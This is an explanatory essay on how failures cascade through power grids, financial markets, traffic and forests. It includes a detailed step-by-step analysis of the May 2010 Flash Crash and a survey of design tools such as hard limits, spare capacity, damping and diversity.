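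Applying the same formula to financial markets has led to a long dispute. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied price changes in a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. In their model, news causes some price changes, and each change can trigger others. They estimated that each change directly triggered an average of about 0.3 others in 1998 and more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. The expected total number of changes per piece of news would then have risen from about 1.4 to more than 3.3.

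*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) analysed the same contract over 14 years and concluded that the number had been close to 1 all along. On this account, bursts of trading are no more likely than before, but they unfold much faster. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) replied that five features of such data, including changes in the background level of activity, tend to push the estimate up. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) reproduced the rise with a fixed 30-second measuring window, but not when it halved the window every 18 months to match the market's increasing speed. This suggests that reactions had become faster rather than more numerous.

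Price changes are ordinary and mostly harmless, so none of these estimates is a probability of a crash. The dispute matters to designers because 0.7 and 0.99 imply totals of 3.3 and 100 events, and millions of recorded events did not settle which estimate was closer. Measuring the individual reactions, where possible, is safer than inferring *R* from a record of the whole system's behavior.

### Load that moves to the neighbours

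A power line's failure can trigger others partly because its current has to flow somewhere else. Take five lines that each have a capacity of 100 and share the load equally. If each carries 75 and one fails, the other four carry 93.75 each and survive. If each carries 85, the remaining four must carry 106.25 each, and all of them overload. This happens whenever the initial load is above 80 per line. Losing one line is therefore harmless at a load of 79 but brings down all five at 81, even though the two loads look much the same in normal operation.

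Real lines differ in their spare capacity. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model of *N* lines in which each failure adds a load of λ/*N* to every surviving line. If spare capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each failure pushes about *N* × λ/*N* = λ lines over their limit. So λ is this model's *R*, and its critical value is 1. If the operator halves every line's spare capacity to save money, each failure pushes about twice as many lines over their limit, so *R* doubles.

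Equal sharing is a simplification, because current and traffic take particular routes. In *The Many Faces of Resilience*, Lewis simulated a network with randomly placed links and found worst-case overloading of 175% after removing a single link. A designer therefore needs to know where each part's load would go if that part failed, as well as the system's total spare capacity. Computers can also create a feedback loop, because a program whose request times out may send it again and add to the load that caused the delay. An overload that outlasts its original trigger in this way is called a metastable failure.

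### Forced selling

In markets, a rule that keeps each fund's leverage at a target can destabilize prices. Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, of which it borrowed 90, leaving 10 in equity. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10, and a program keeps it there. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, the assets are worth 99, the debt is still 90 and the equity is 9. At a leverage of 10, equity of 9 supports only 90 in assets, so the program sells 9 in assets and uses the money to repay debt.

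The effect on the price depends on liquidity, the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%, selling 9 units lowers it by a further 0.45%, so the loop gain is about 0.45. At 0.1% per unit, the gain is about 0.9. If the gain stayed constant, the total fall would follow the same formula as the chain of failures, but it declines because the fund has less left to sell after each round. The last column of the table accounts for this decline, assuming that the fund sells each batch before the price moves.

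| Price fall per unit sold | Initial loop gain | Total fall at constant gain | Total fall as the fund shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.45 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10% | 4.1% |

Lower leverage weakens the loop. A fund with assets of 100 and a leverage target of 5 would have to sell only 4 after the same 1% fall, which gives a loop gain of 0.4 at the higher price impact.

Gains also add up across funds. At a price impact of 0.05%, two identical funds that hold the same shares have a combined loop gain of 0.9, and a third raises it to 1.35. The fall would then accelerate until the funds had shrunk enough or other investors found the price low enough to buy. A manager who tested only their own fund would have found a gain of 0.45, which would seem safe. Price impact also rises when other traders withdraw, as many did in the Flash Crash of May 2010, so a safe loop may become unsafe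 once selling has started.

### Shared models and shared parts

Three funds with the same rule are an example of herding, in which many systems act the same way at once because they share signals, data or models. Sharing also stops their mistakes from cancelling out. Suppose 100 trading programs each typically buy or sell one share too many. If their errors are independent, the total error is typically √100 = 10 shares. If they all make the same error because they share a model, the total is 100 shares. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of any two programs raises the typical total from 10 shares to √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1), or about 33. The same arithmetic would apply to 100 software agents that run on one language model and misread the same message.

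Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue that uniformity also makes traffic unstable. In their experiment, a line of 25 human-driven cars damped small disturbances. No comparable recording existed for a long line of cars using cruise control, so they simulated such a line with values fitted by Gunter and colleagues. The simulated line developed six bands of slow traffic that moved backwards and grew. Zhou, Jin and colleagues suggest that variety in people's behaviour prevents small errors from synchronising.

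But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the two lines differed in how they reacted as well as in how similar their cars were. A line of identical cars would also damp the disturbance if each car reduced it by 10%. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that people driving above a certain speed leave much larger gaps than a fixed time gap would require. A manufacturer could program every car to do that. Human drivers also don't always damp disturbances. In an experiment from 2008, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. The case for variety is stronger where machines make separate judgements whose errors can cancel out, as the trading programs do.

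Shared equipment can have a similar effect to a shared model. In Dobson and colleagues' records, 8.4% of cascades began with two outages at once. If the initial outages had been independent, the share should have been at most 0.2%. In more than half of these pairs, the lines met at a common point, compared with 2% for pairs drawn at random in proportion to how often each line failed. Dobson and colleagues think a likely cause is the design of substations, where certain faults make the breakers disconnect two lines together. A diagram of power flow alone would miss this connection, so the list has to include shared equipment.

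### Whether some accidents are normal

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them, because they combine two properties. Their interactions are complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow each other quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. Complexity produces unforeseen combinations of small failures, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

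His leading case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident came from an unfamiliar combination of the valve, the light and the operators' rule against overfilling, each of which was familiar on its own.

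From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers are complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents there are rare given the danger. The researchers attributed this to practices such as constant training, people checking one another's work, open reporting of small mistakes and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency.

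A good safety record is only weak evidence against Perrow, since a rare disaster may not occur for many years, as with design B in the earlier example. But his claim is also hard to refute, because he didn't say how often normal accidents should occur, so any number of safe years could be attributed to luck. Lewis also complains that Perrow never identified the force that couples one fault to the next. Measuring quantities such as loop gain and *R* addresses part of that complaint, but only for connections that somebody has thought to include.

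For automated systems, much depends on whether people can act between one step of a cascade and the next. An aircraft carrier crew's practices work because the crew has time, if only seconds, to see that something is wrong and call off a landing. Power grids are in between: according to Dobson and colleagues, automatic protection finishes its work within a minute, while operators usually need up to an hour. Trading programs can go round a loop many times before a person has read the first alarm, so Perrow's pessimism is more convincing there. Slowing the reactions down would give people time to intervene, but a delay in the wrong place can turn a correction into an oscillation.

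## The Flash Crash of May 2010, step by step

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indexes fell by about 5% in five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, though no news could explain either move. Two regulators investigated it: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares.

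The crash began in E-mini futures, which are electronically traded contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against falling prices. Market makers continually offer both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the small difference between the two prices without holding many contracts. High-frequency traders use fast programs to buy and sell far more often, and they also rarely hold many contracts for long. All times below are New York time.

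### A selling program with no price limit

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The rule adapts the order to the market. If 30,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 2,700, and if trading slows to 10,000, it tries to sell only 900. This works as long as heavy trading means that many people want to buy. But heavy volume doesn't guarantee liquidity. Suppose the program sells one contract to a fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, who sells it to a pension fund. The market records four trades, although only one investor has taken on a contract to keep. The program counts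 all four and sells more. (This loop alone would have a gain above 1 only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times in a minute.)

Meanwhile, the E-mini's waiting buy orders were disappearing. They covered about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40, and only 1,000 about four minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation.

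The usual signs would have given a trader little warning. Orders within about 0.1% of the current price held steady all morning and for most of the afternoon, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices dropped. The orders that disappeared first were further from the current price, where they would have mattered only in a large fall. As with return time in the rainforest model, measurements taken near the normal state did not show that the system had become less protected against a large disturbance.

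### Fourteen seconds of rapid reselling

High-frequency traders and market makers bought some of the first contracts, but they had little capacity to hold more. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before. It classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these never held more than about 4,000 contracts during those four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500.

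Once the fast traders had bought what they were willing to hold, they began to sell, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were trading roughly 1,900 contracts a second, while the whole market had averaged about 99 a second over the three previous days. The high volume was therefore a poor guide to how many contracts traders wanted to keep.

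Long-term investors sold more contracts than they bought, and other traders bought most of the difference. Kirilenko and colleagues think many of these traders were arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has two prices. If the E-mini trades at 1,080 while the index calculated from share prices is 1,090, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares and gain about 10 points, less costs. This raises the price of the future and lowers the price of the shares. Many arbitrageurs sold SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares and itself trades like a share, so the selling spread from futures to the share market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%, and SPY fell with it.

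### The five-second pause

The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, a Chicago exchange company. The platform has a circuit breaker, a preset rule that pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it responds to chains of stop orders, which are investors' instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. When few buyers remain, one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the resulting trades would move the E-mini's price outside a range of six index points either way, or a little over half a percent, the platform stops matching buyers with sellers. For five seconds traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. The platform then holds an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to find a single price at which to resume.

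The breaker tripped at 2:45:28. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

In a statement the day after the regulators' report came out, CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders time to supply buy orders, which led to the recovery. The timing and the behaviour of the selling program both support this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 6,000 a minute. Prices rose while it was selling more than twice as fast as before, so the recovery must have come from returning buyers rather than from an end to the selling. It is harder to establish whether the pause brought them back. A price 5% lower might have attracted them anyway, and there was no second E-mini market without a pause for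 comparison. CME Group also had an interest in crediting the pause, since it had built the mechanism and was urging regulators to require something similar in other markets.

### Why individual shares kept falling

The pause stopped trading only in the futures. While the E-mini and SPY were recovering, several hundred individual shares and funds kept falling, some to a penny or less.

Over the summer, SEC staff interviewed the firms that normally buy and sell these shares all day. Most said they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast and their systems had reached preset limits on holdings, risk or losses. They couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data. Trading on faulty data would have been unsafe, and many didn't want to trade even if the prices were real. Berman recalled that the staff had expected to hear about technical conflicts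 between exchanges, such as the New York Stock Exchange slowing trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, but most firms said these had not hindered them.

Firms that abandoned a falling market have a reason to call their withdrawal prudent. But the order records, which the staff collected separately, also showed buyers disappearing from the share market after 2:45. Each firm's decision was sensible for that firm, but together the decisions had the same effect as the fifty driverless cars that all stop on the roads around a hospital.

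During CME's five-second pause in E-mini trading, nobody could sell, so buy orders could accumulate. But when a firm paused by switching off its own buying program, sell orders kept arriving and traded against whatever buy orders remained. Berman pointed out that the firms' pauses had started at different times and worked in different ways, so the market was never fully open or fully closed.

Trading in the household goods maker Procter & Gamble shows how far buyers had withdrawn. In one minute its shares went from 23% down on the day to 36% down, and almost 500,000 of them changed hands. They then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman was struck that nobody in the whole market had put up $25 million for shares in one of America's best-known companies at a 23% discount.

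In other shares the genuine buyers ran out, and sell orders were matched with stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, often a penny, that market makers post when they have to show a price but don't want to trade. Suppose the waiting buy orders for a $40 share are for 200 shares at $39.90, 300 at $39.50 and any number at $0.01. An investor who asks to sell 1,000 shares at the best available price gets $7,980 for the first 200, $11,850 for the next 300 and $5 for the last 500. If the two genuine buyers have withdrawn, the investor gets $10 for all 1,000. Many of the stop orders that ordinary investors had left as protection became orders to sell at any price, which are safe only while somebody is offering a reasonable one.

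### Prices came back, but some losses stood

Most shares had returned to reasonable prices by 3:08. According to a preliminary SEC report, officials from the stock exchanges agreed on a common rule as the markets closed. They would cancel any trade between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40.

The SEC first counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. The September report put the totals at more than 300 securities and over 20,000 cancelled trades, many from ordinary investors' orders. Preliminary data in SEC and CFTC (2010) show about 7.1 million trades in those twenty minutes, so the exchanges cancelled roughly 3 in every 1,000.

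For a share that last traded at $40, the rule cancelled sales at $16 or below. An investor who sold at $15 got the share back, but one who sold at $17 had to pay about $40 to buy it again an hour later. Procter & Gamble fell 36%, well short of the 60% limit, so investors who sold at the bottom kept their losses and the buyers kept their gains.

The rule could also hurt people who had stepped in to buy. If a trader bought that share at $15 and sold it at $35 two minutes later, the exchange would cancel the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have to buy a share for $40 to deliver on the sale, losing $5. Because the exchanges chose the 60% limit after the event, nobody buying at 2:47 could know which trades would stand. CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance.

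The index recovered quickly from a large deviation, but an investor whose stop order sold at half price suffered an irreversible loss. The afternoon would therefore count as a success under a resilience goal stated only in terms of prices, but not under one that protected investors.

### The dispute over the cause

The trade publication FOW headlined its article on the September report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit". He described a market that was already nervous about economic news from Europe and short of buyers, and that went into shock when the large order arrived.

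CME Group objected to the emphasis on one order. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, the fund manager had a legitimate reason to sell, and the program sold more than half of them while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the program made less than 5% of all sales. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports a statement in which the American fund manager Waddell & Reed similarly defended its sale of 75,000 contracts that day. The firm believed that it was one of 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily.

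These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because so much of the volume was fast traders reselling the same contracts. A better comparison is with contracts that somebody had to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that while the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in almost the same period. Without it, if everyone else had behaved the same way, long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced. Others might have behaved differently, but the figures make it hard to treat the order as one among 250.

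Berman also answered the objection that the program's sales did not coincide with the sharpest falls. He argued that the order changed how other traders behaved and that this took several minutes to spread through the market, so a small share of sales in the steepest minutes is compatible with a large effect.

How the program sold is disputed too. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it less likely to have pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues counter this by citing Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

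Other accounts blame high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found little evidence that the usual relationship between these traders' holdings and prices changed during the fall, though it did change for market makers. In a 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

The same behaviour can do more harm in a thinner market. On the three days before the crash, the 16 accounts made about 34% of the sales that used up waiting buy orders, but 55% in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. They were especially active in taking the last orders at the old price, and they did much the same on 6 May. The effect is small when tens of thousands of buy orders are waiting behind those, but it was probably larger at 2:45, when there were about a thousand. Shortly before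 the pause, the fast traders also quickly sold off some 2,000 contracts, and the price fell significantly further. In the share market, Berman found no support for claims that they had started the wave of selling or that they had steadied prices. They moved with the market as it fell, and their activity dropped considerably after 2:45.

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and recovery. If it did, sellers of futures lost the extra buyers that arbitrage usually brings from the share market. This seems to contradict the regulators' view that arbitrage carried the fall into shares, but both could be right if the link worked until about 2:44 and failed in the final minute or so. A designer who blames arbitrage for spreading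 the fall would weaken the link between the markets, while one who blames its failure would try to keep the link working under stress.

Nearly five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, and alleged that his orders on 6 May had contributed to it. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others. Large false sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell, so buyers may hold back or lower their offers. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea is strong evidence that he deceived other traders but weak evidence of how much of the fall he caused, because buyers also had reason to worry about the news from Europe and the falling price. Measuring his effect would require knowing how many buy orders would have been waiting at 2:40 without him.

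The best-supported explanation for how the fall began is a large sell order in a market short of buyers. Fast reselling, broken arbitrage and spoofing may each have deepened the fall, but nobody has established by how much.

### Where resistance failed

CME Group said that its markets had functioned properly that day and that its limits on credit, order size and price had worked as designed. Every control can work as designed and still leave the market unprotected. A limit on order size would have stopped something like Citigroup's mistyped basket in 2022 if it had arrived as one order. But the 75,000 contracts arrived as many orders of ordinary size, which a check on single orders would not have stopped. The total had to be controlled in the selling program, which could have slowed down when the price dropped, but its instructions did not take price into account.

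The market's other protection was traders' willingness to buy and hold for a while, which nobody trading the E-mini was obliged to do. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which being constantly ready to trade is expensive, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden excess of sellers, and prices can crash without any bad news. The figures from 6 May fit the model. The fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, equal to a little over two minutes of the program's selling at its average pace before the pause.

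## Building systems that resist

Each tool for resisting disturbances weakens only some of the paths along which they grow, so the designer has to match the tool to the path. In the Flash Crash, for example, limits on order size did not restrain a large sale that was split into ordinary-sized orders. Every tool also reduces speed or efficiency, or prevents some useful actions.

### Limits on what a machine may do

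A hard limit refuses an action before it reaches anyone else, so a fault stays where it began even when the loop gain outside is high. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires such limits for American brokers that trade directly on a stock exchange. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject likely mistakes, such as orders with an unreasonable price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year. *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, quotes a statement of the rule's purpose, which includes protecting other traders and the stability of the financial system.

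The rule mentions checks on single orders and checks on orders over a short period, which stop different faults. A limit of 10,000 shares per order doesn't stop a faulty program from sending 500 orders of 9,000 shares in a minute, but a limit of 50,000 shares per minute stops it at the sixth order.

A price collar rejects trades too far from a recent price. In the earlier example of a $40 share, genuine buyers wanted only 500 shares. With a collar 10% below $40, an investor selling 1,000 shares gets $19,830 for those 500 and keeps the other 500. The collar blocks sales at absurd prices, so they can't trigger the next stop order, but an investor who needs all the money that day doesn't get it.

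Rate limits weaken loops in which activity leads to more activity. If the E-mini program had been capped at 1,000 contracts a minute, the fast traders' reselling could not have pushed its sales above that rate. But the sale would have taken at least 75 minutes instead of about 20, and the fund manager would have faced the risk of falling prices for longer.

Tight limits also block good actions. Suppose one order in 10,000 is a mistake, and a check catches 99% of mistakes but also refuses 0.1% of good orders. Out of a million orders, the check refuses 99 mistakes and about 1,000 good orders. About ten in eleven refusals are therefore wrong, and staff who notice this may start to override all of them.

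### Spare capacity and backups

Spare capacity lets components take on a failed neighbour's load without becoming overloaded. The five power lines in the earlier example could survive the loss of one only if each normally carried at most 80% of its capacity. For *N* such lines the limit is (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 90% for ten. To survive two failures, five lines can normally carry only 60% each, which leaves 40% of their capacity idle.

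The location of spare capacity also matters. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) modelled banks that lend to one another. When some banks had far more links than others, the network coped better with random failures but worse with the failure of its most connected banks. In highly connected networks, larger capital reserves at a few big banks significantly reduced the chance of contagion.

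Redundancy provides a second component that can take over if the first fails. If each fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same software fault, both fail on about 0.11% of days. The owner still pays for two components and must also build and test the mechanism that switches between them.

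### Damping and separate thresholds

Damping makes each reaction smaller than the error that prompted it, which lowers the loop gain. Take the earlier cloud service with ten surplus servers and a reading that is a minute old. If the program removes a fraction *a* of the surplus it reads, the surplus *x* follows

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *a* *x*(*t* − 1)

The swings die away if *a* is below 1, and there are none if it is ¼ or lower. Damping beyond that point only slows the correction. With *a* = ¼, the surplus falls below one server after seven minutes. With *a* = 0.1 it takes 21 minutes, during which the company pays for servers it doesn't need.

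Damping on a road requires more space between cars. At 30 metres a second, with cars five metres long, doubling the time gap from one second to two cuts a lane's capacity from about 3,100 cars an hour to about 1,700.

A program that switches equipment on and off can oscillate even with perfect readings. If it adds a server when the average load exceeds 80% and removes one below 70%, four servers at 81% become five at 65%. The program then removes the new server, the load returns to 81%, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the threshold for switching off has to be below 80% × 4/5 = 64%. If the designer chooses 50%, the cycle stops, but five servers may run at 55% when four could do the same work at 69%.

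A minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, also prevents rapid cycling but delays urgent switches. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) includes dwell time in a proposed design for company software run by agents, but reports no measurements.

### Diversity of models and data

Diversity weakens herding because different errors partly cancel out. The 100 trading programs in the earlier example had a total error of 100 shares when they shared one model. If they are divided equally among *m* models with independent errors, the typical total is 100/√*m*. Using four models halves the error to 50 shares, but halving it again to 25 takes 16 models in total.

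The additional models may also be worse. If three of the four typically err by two shares instead of one, the total error is 25 × √(1 + 4 + 4 + 4), or about 90, which is little better than using the best model everywhere. Each model needs its own testing and maintenance. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors, since the suppliers may have trained their models on the same data.

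### Protection in the wrong place

Designers usually put protection where they expect trouble, which can leave a system more exposed elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle studied this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if a tree stands there, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. When trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density until most of the trees join into one large cluster, and then it falls.

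Carlson and Doyle instead planted trees one at a time, always on the square that gave the best expected yield for a known pattern of sparks. This produced yields above 90%. The empty squares formed firebreaks around compact blocks of trees, which were smaller where sparks were more common. But a single tree in a firebreak could let a fire through, and a change in the pattern of sparks made large fires much more common.

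A forest of 1,000 trees illustrates the arithmetic. Half the trees are in the west and half in the east, and 90% of fires start in the west. The forester can divide the forest into 12 blocks, and each fire burns one block. The best plan puts nine blocks in the west and three in the east, for an average loss of 0.9 × 500/9 + 0.1 × 500/3, or about 67 trees per fire. Six blocks on each side would lose 83. If a new road moves 90% of the fires to the east, the nine-and-three plan loses an average of 156 trees per fire, while the even split still loses 83.

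A compromise with eight blocks in the west and four in the east loses 69 trees per fire under the original conditions and 119 after the road opens. The worst single fire burns 125 trees instead of 167. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* argues for a similar compromise, a forest design that avoids total ruin and is more robust than the highest-yielding one even when the designer makes no errors. Carlson and Doyle say their model is not meant to represent any specific system, so their comparisons with computer networks and power grids are suggestive but don't test the theory.

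Most networks of machines have no single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) adapts the forest model to many self-interested owners. An owner who leaves a strip bare as a firebreak loses timber, while the neighbours get some of the protection, so each owner has a reason to leave the job to someone else. Banks have a similar problem. After the financial crisis, May and Arinaminpathy observed in *Systemic risk* (2009) that risk management within individual banks had grown more complex without matching attention to the whole system.

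### When links share losses and when they spread them

Loans between banks can divide a loss among many lenders, but they can also cause more banks to fail. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, found that contagion may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it occurs. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 4% of its assets and has lent 20% of its assets in equal amounts to *k* other banks. If one borrower fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 20/*k*% of its assets. It fails if it has four borrowers, because it loses 5%, but survives if it has ten, because it loses only 2%. Even with ten borrowers, it would fail if three of them did.

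*Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes how failures spread through a random network of banks. With very few links, a failure can't travel far. With more links, banks that one failure can topple become connected to each other, and large cascades are possible. With still more links, most banks can survive a single failure, and cascades become rare. The network is dangerous just before cascades disappear, because the few that do start can leave well-connected banks with several failed borrowers at once. Gai and Kapadia concluded that the fact that the financial system survived fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future robustness.

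The size of the shock matters as well as the number of links. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, considered *n* banks that each earn *a* and owe *v* to outside creditors, such as depositors, who get paid first. Each bank also owes *y* to other banks, which owe it the same amount in total. A shock reduces one bank's income by ε. In the basic version of the model, the critical size is

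ε\* = *n*(*a* − *v*)

which is all the spare cash in the system. Take four banks with *a* = 11, *v* = 10 and *y* = 6, so that each has spare cash of 1 and the critical size is 4. The table compares three ways to arrange the same debts.

| Who each bank owes | Failures after a shock of 3.5 | Failures after a shock of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to the next bank in a ring | 3 | 4 |
| 2 to each of the other three banks | 1 | 4 |
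| 6 to a single partner, in two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

After the smaller shock, the first bank is 2.5 short on its debts to other banks. In the ring, the second bank bears all of that, uses up its spare 1 and passes on a shortfall of 1.5. The third passes on 0.5, which the fourth can absorb. When the first bank instead owes money to all three others, each loses about 0.83 and survives.

A shock of 8 exceeds the system's spare cash and brings down every bank in the ring and the fully connected network. With separate pairs, only the first bank and its partner fail, because the other two have lent them nothing. But the first bank's outside creditors lose 6 with separate pairs, compared with 4 in the fully connected network. Whether separate pairs are better therefore depends on whether the goal is to protect the banks or their outside creditors.

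Simultaneous shocks reduce the range of shock sizes for which dense links help. If *p* banks suffer shocks, the critical size per shock falls to *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*. In the example, two shocks of 3.5 bring down all four banks in the fully connected network, which could absorb either shock alone. Banks that use the same faulty model are more likely to suffer shocks together.

These results assume large debts between banks, since small debts don't spread failures in any arrangement. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) reports that with other patterns of shocks, an intermediate density of links can minimise contagion. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) also found that networks with the same average number of links could amplify shocks very differently. A designer therefore needs to test specific arrangements against both small and large shocks. In a cloud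 service, for example, a pool of servers shared by all customers absorbs a small surge easily, while separate pools prevent one runaway program from using every server.

### Does preventing small disturbances cause larger ones?

Some ecologists and economists argue that successful resistance makes the next large disturbance worse. Holling claimed that less variability means less resilience, and Holling and Meffe (1996) applied this claim to natural resource agencies in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. Early success leads these agencies to drop research and monitoring, while society comes to depend on their control. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to keep critical types and ranges of natural variation.

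The theory needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can test it. In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) found that its main proponents had expressed it informally and inconsistently. He separated the suppression of natural variation from other problems, such as uniform rules that don't fit local conditions. His preconditions include a complex, poorly understood system and a strong central authority. Even then, he thought some elements of this style of management might be unavoidable or desirable.

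Whether suppression increases harm depends on what builds up in the meantime. Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year and every fire burns all of it. The table shows the average yearly damage when fires come every 10 years and when suppression reduces them to one every 50 years.

| Damage from one fire | Fire every 10 years | Fire every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 × fuel | 10 | 10 |
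| Fuel squared | 10 | 50 |
| Fuel squared, but fuel stops growing after 20 years | 10 | 8 |

Suppression increases the average harm only in the third row, where fuel keeps accumulating and damage grows faster than the fuel. In the second row, it concentrates the same harm in fewer fires.

Real forests differ in the same way. *Effects of Fire Suppression on Ecosystems and Diversity* describes forests adapted to frequent, mild fires. Without those fires they grow too dense, drought and insects kill more trees, and later fires are often larger and more severe. But *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution* found no relationship in sequoia groves between the time since the last fire and the share that burned severely. *Evidence of increasing wildfire damage with decreasing property price in Southern California* distinguishes slower fires that depend on the age of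 the fuel from the wind-driven shrubland fires that cause most of the region's property damage. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* attributes the build-up of fuel there mainly to other causes, abandoned farmland and tree planting.

Suppressing wildfires can make the remaining fires more severe even without extra fuel. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions with different levels of suppression. Crews can put out mild fires most easily, so the fires that escape tend to be extreme. Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned severely more than doubled on average. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression.

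Suppression can make the average fire more severe and still reduce total harm. If a region has 90 mild fires that each do 1 unit of damage and ten severe fires that each do 50, the total is 590 and the average is 5.9. Putting out all the mild fires raises the average to 50 but lowers the total to 500. In Kreider and colleagues' simulations, suppression reduced the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports reductions of up to about 89% in simulations of strong, active suppression. Kreider and colleagues also simulated a strategy that suppressed intense fires more heavily than mild ones, as far as crews could control them. It reduced the share that burned severely by about 15% to 17% compared with no suppression.

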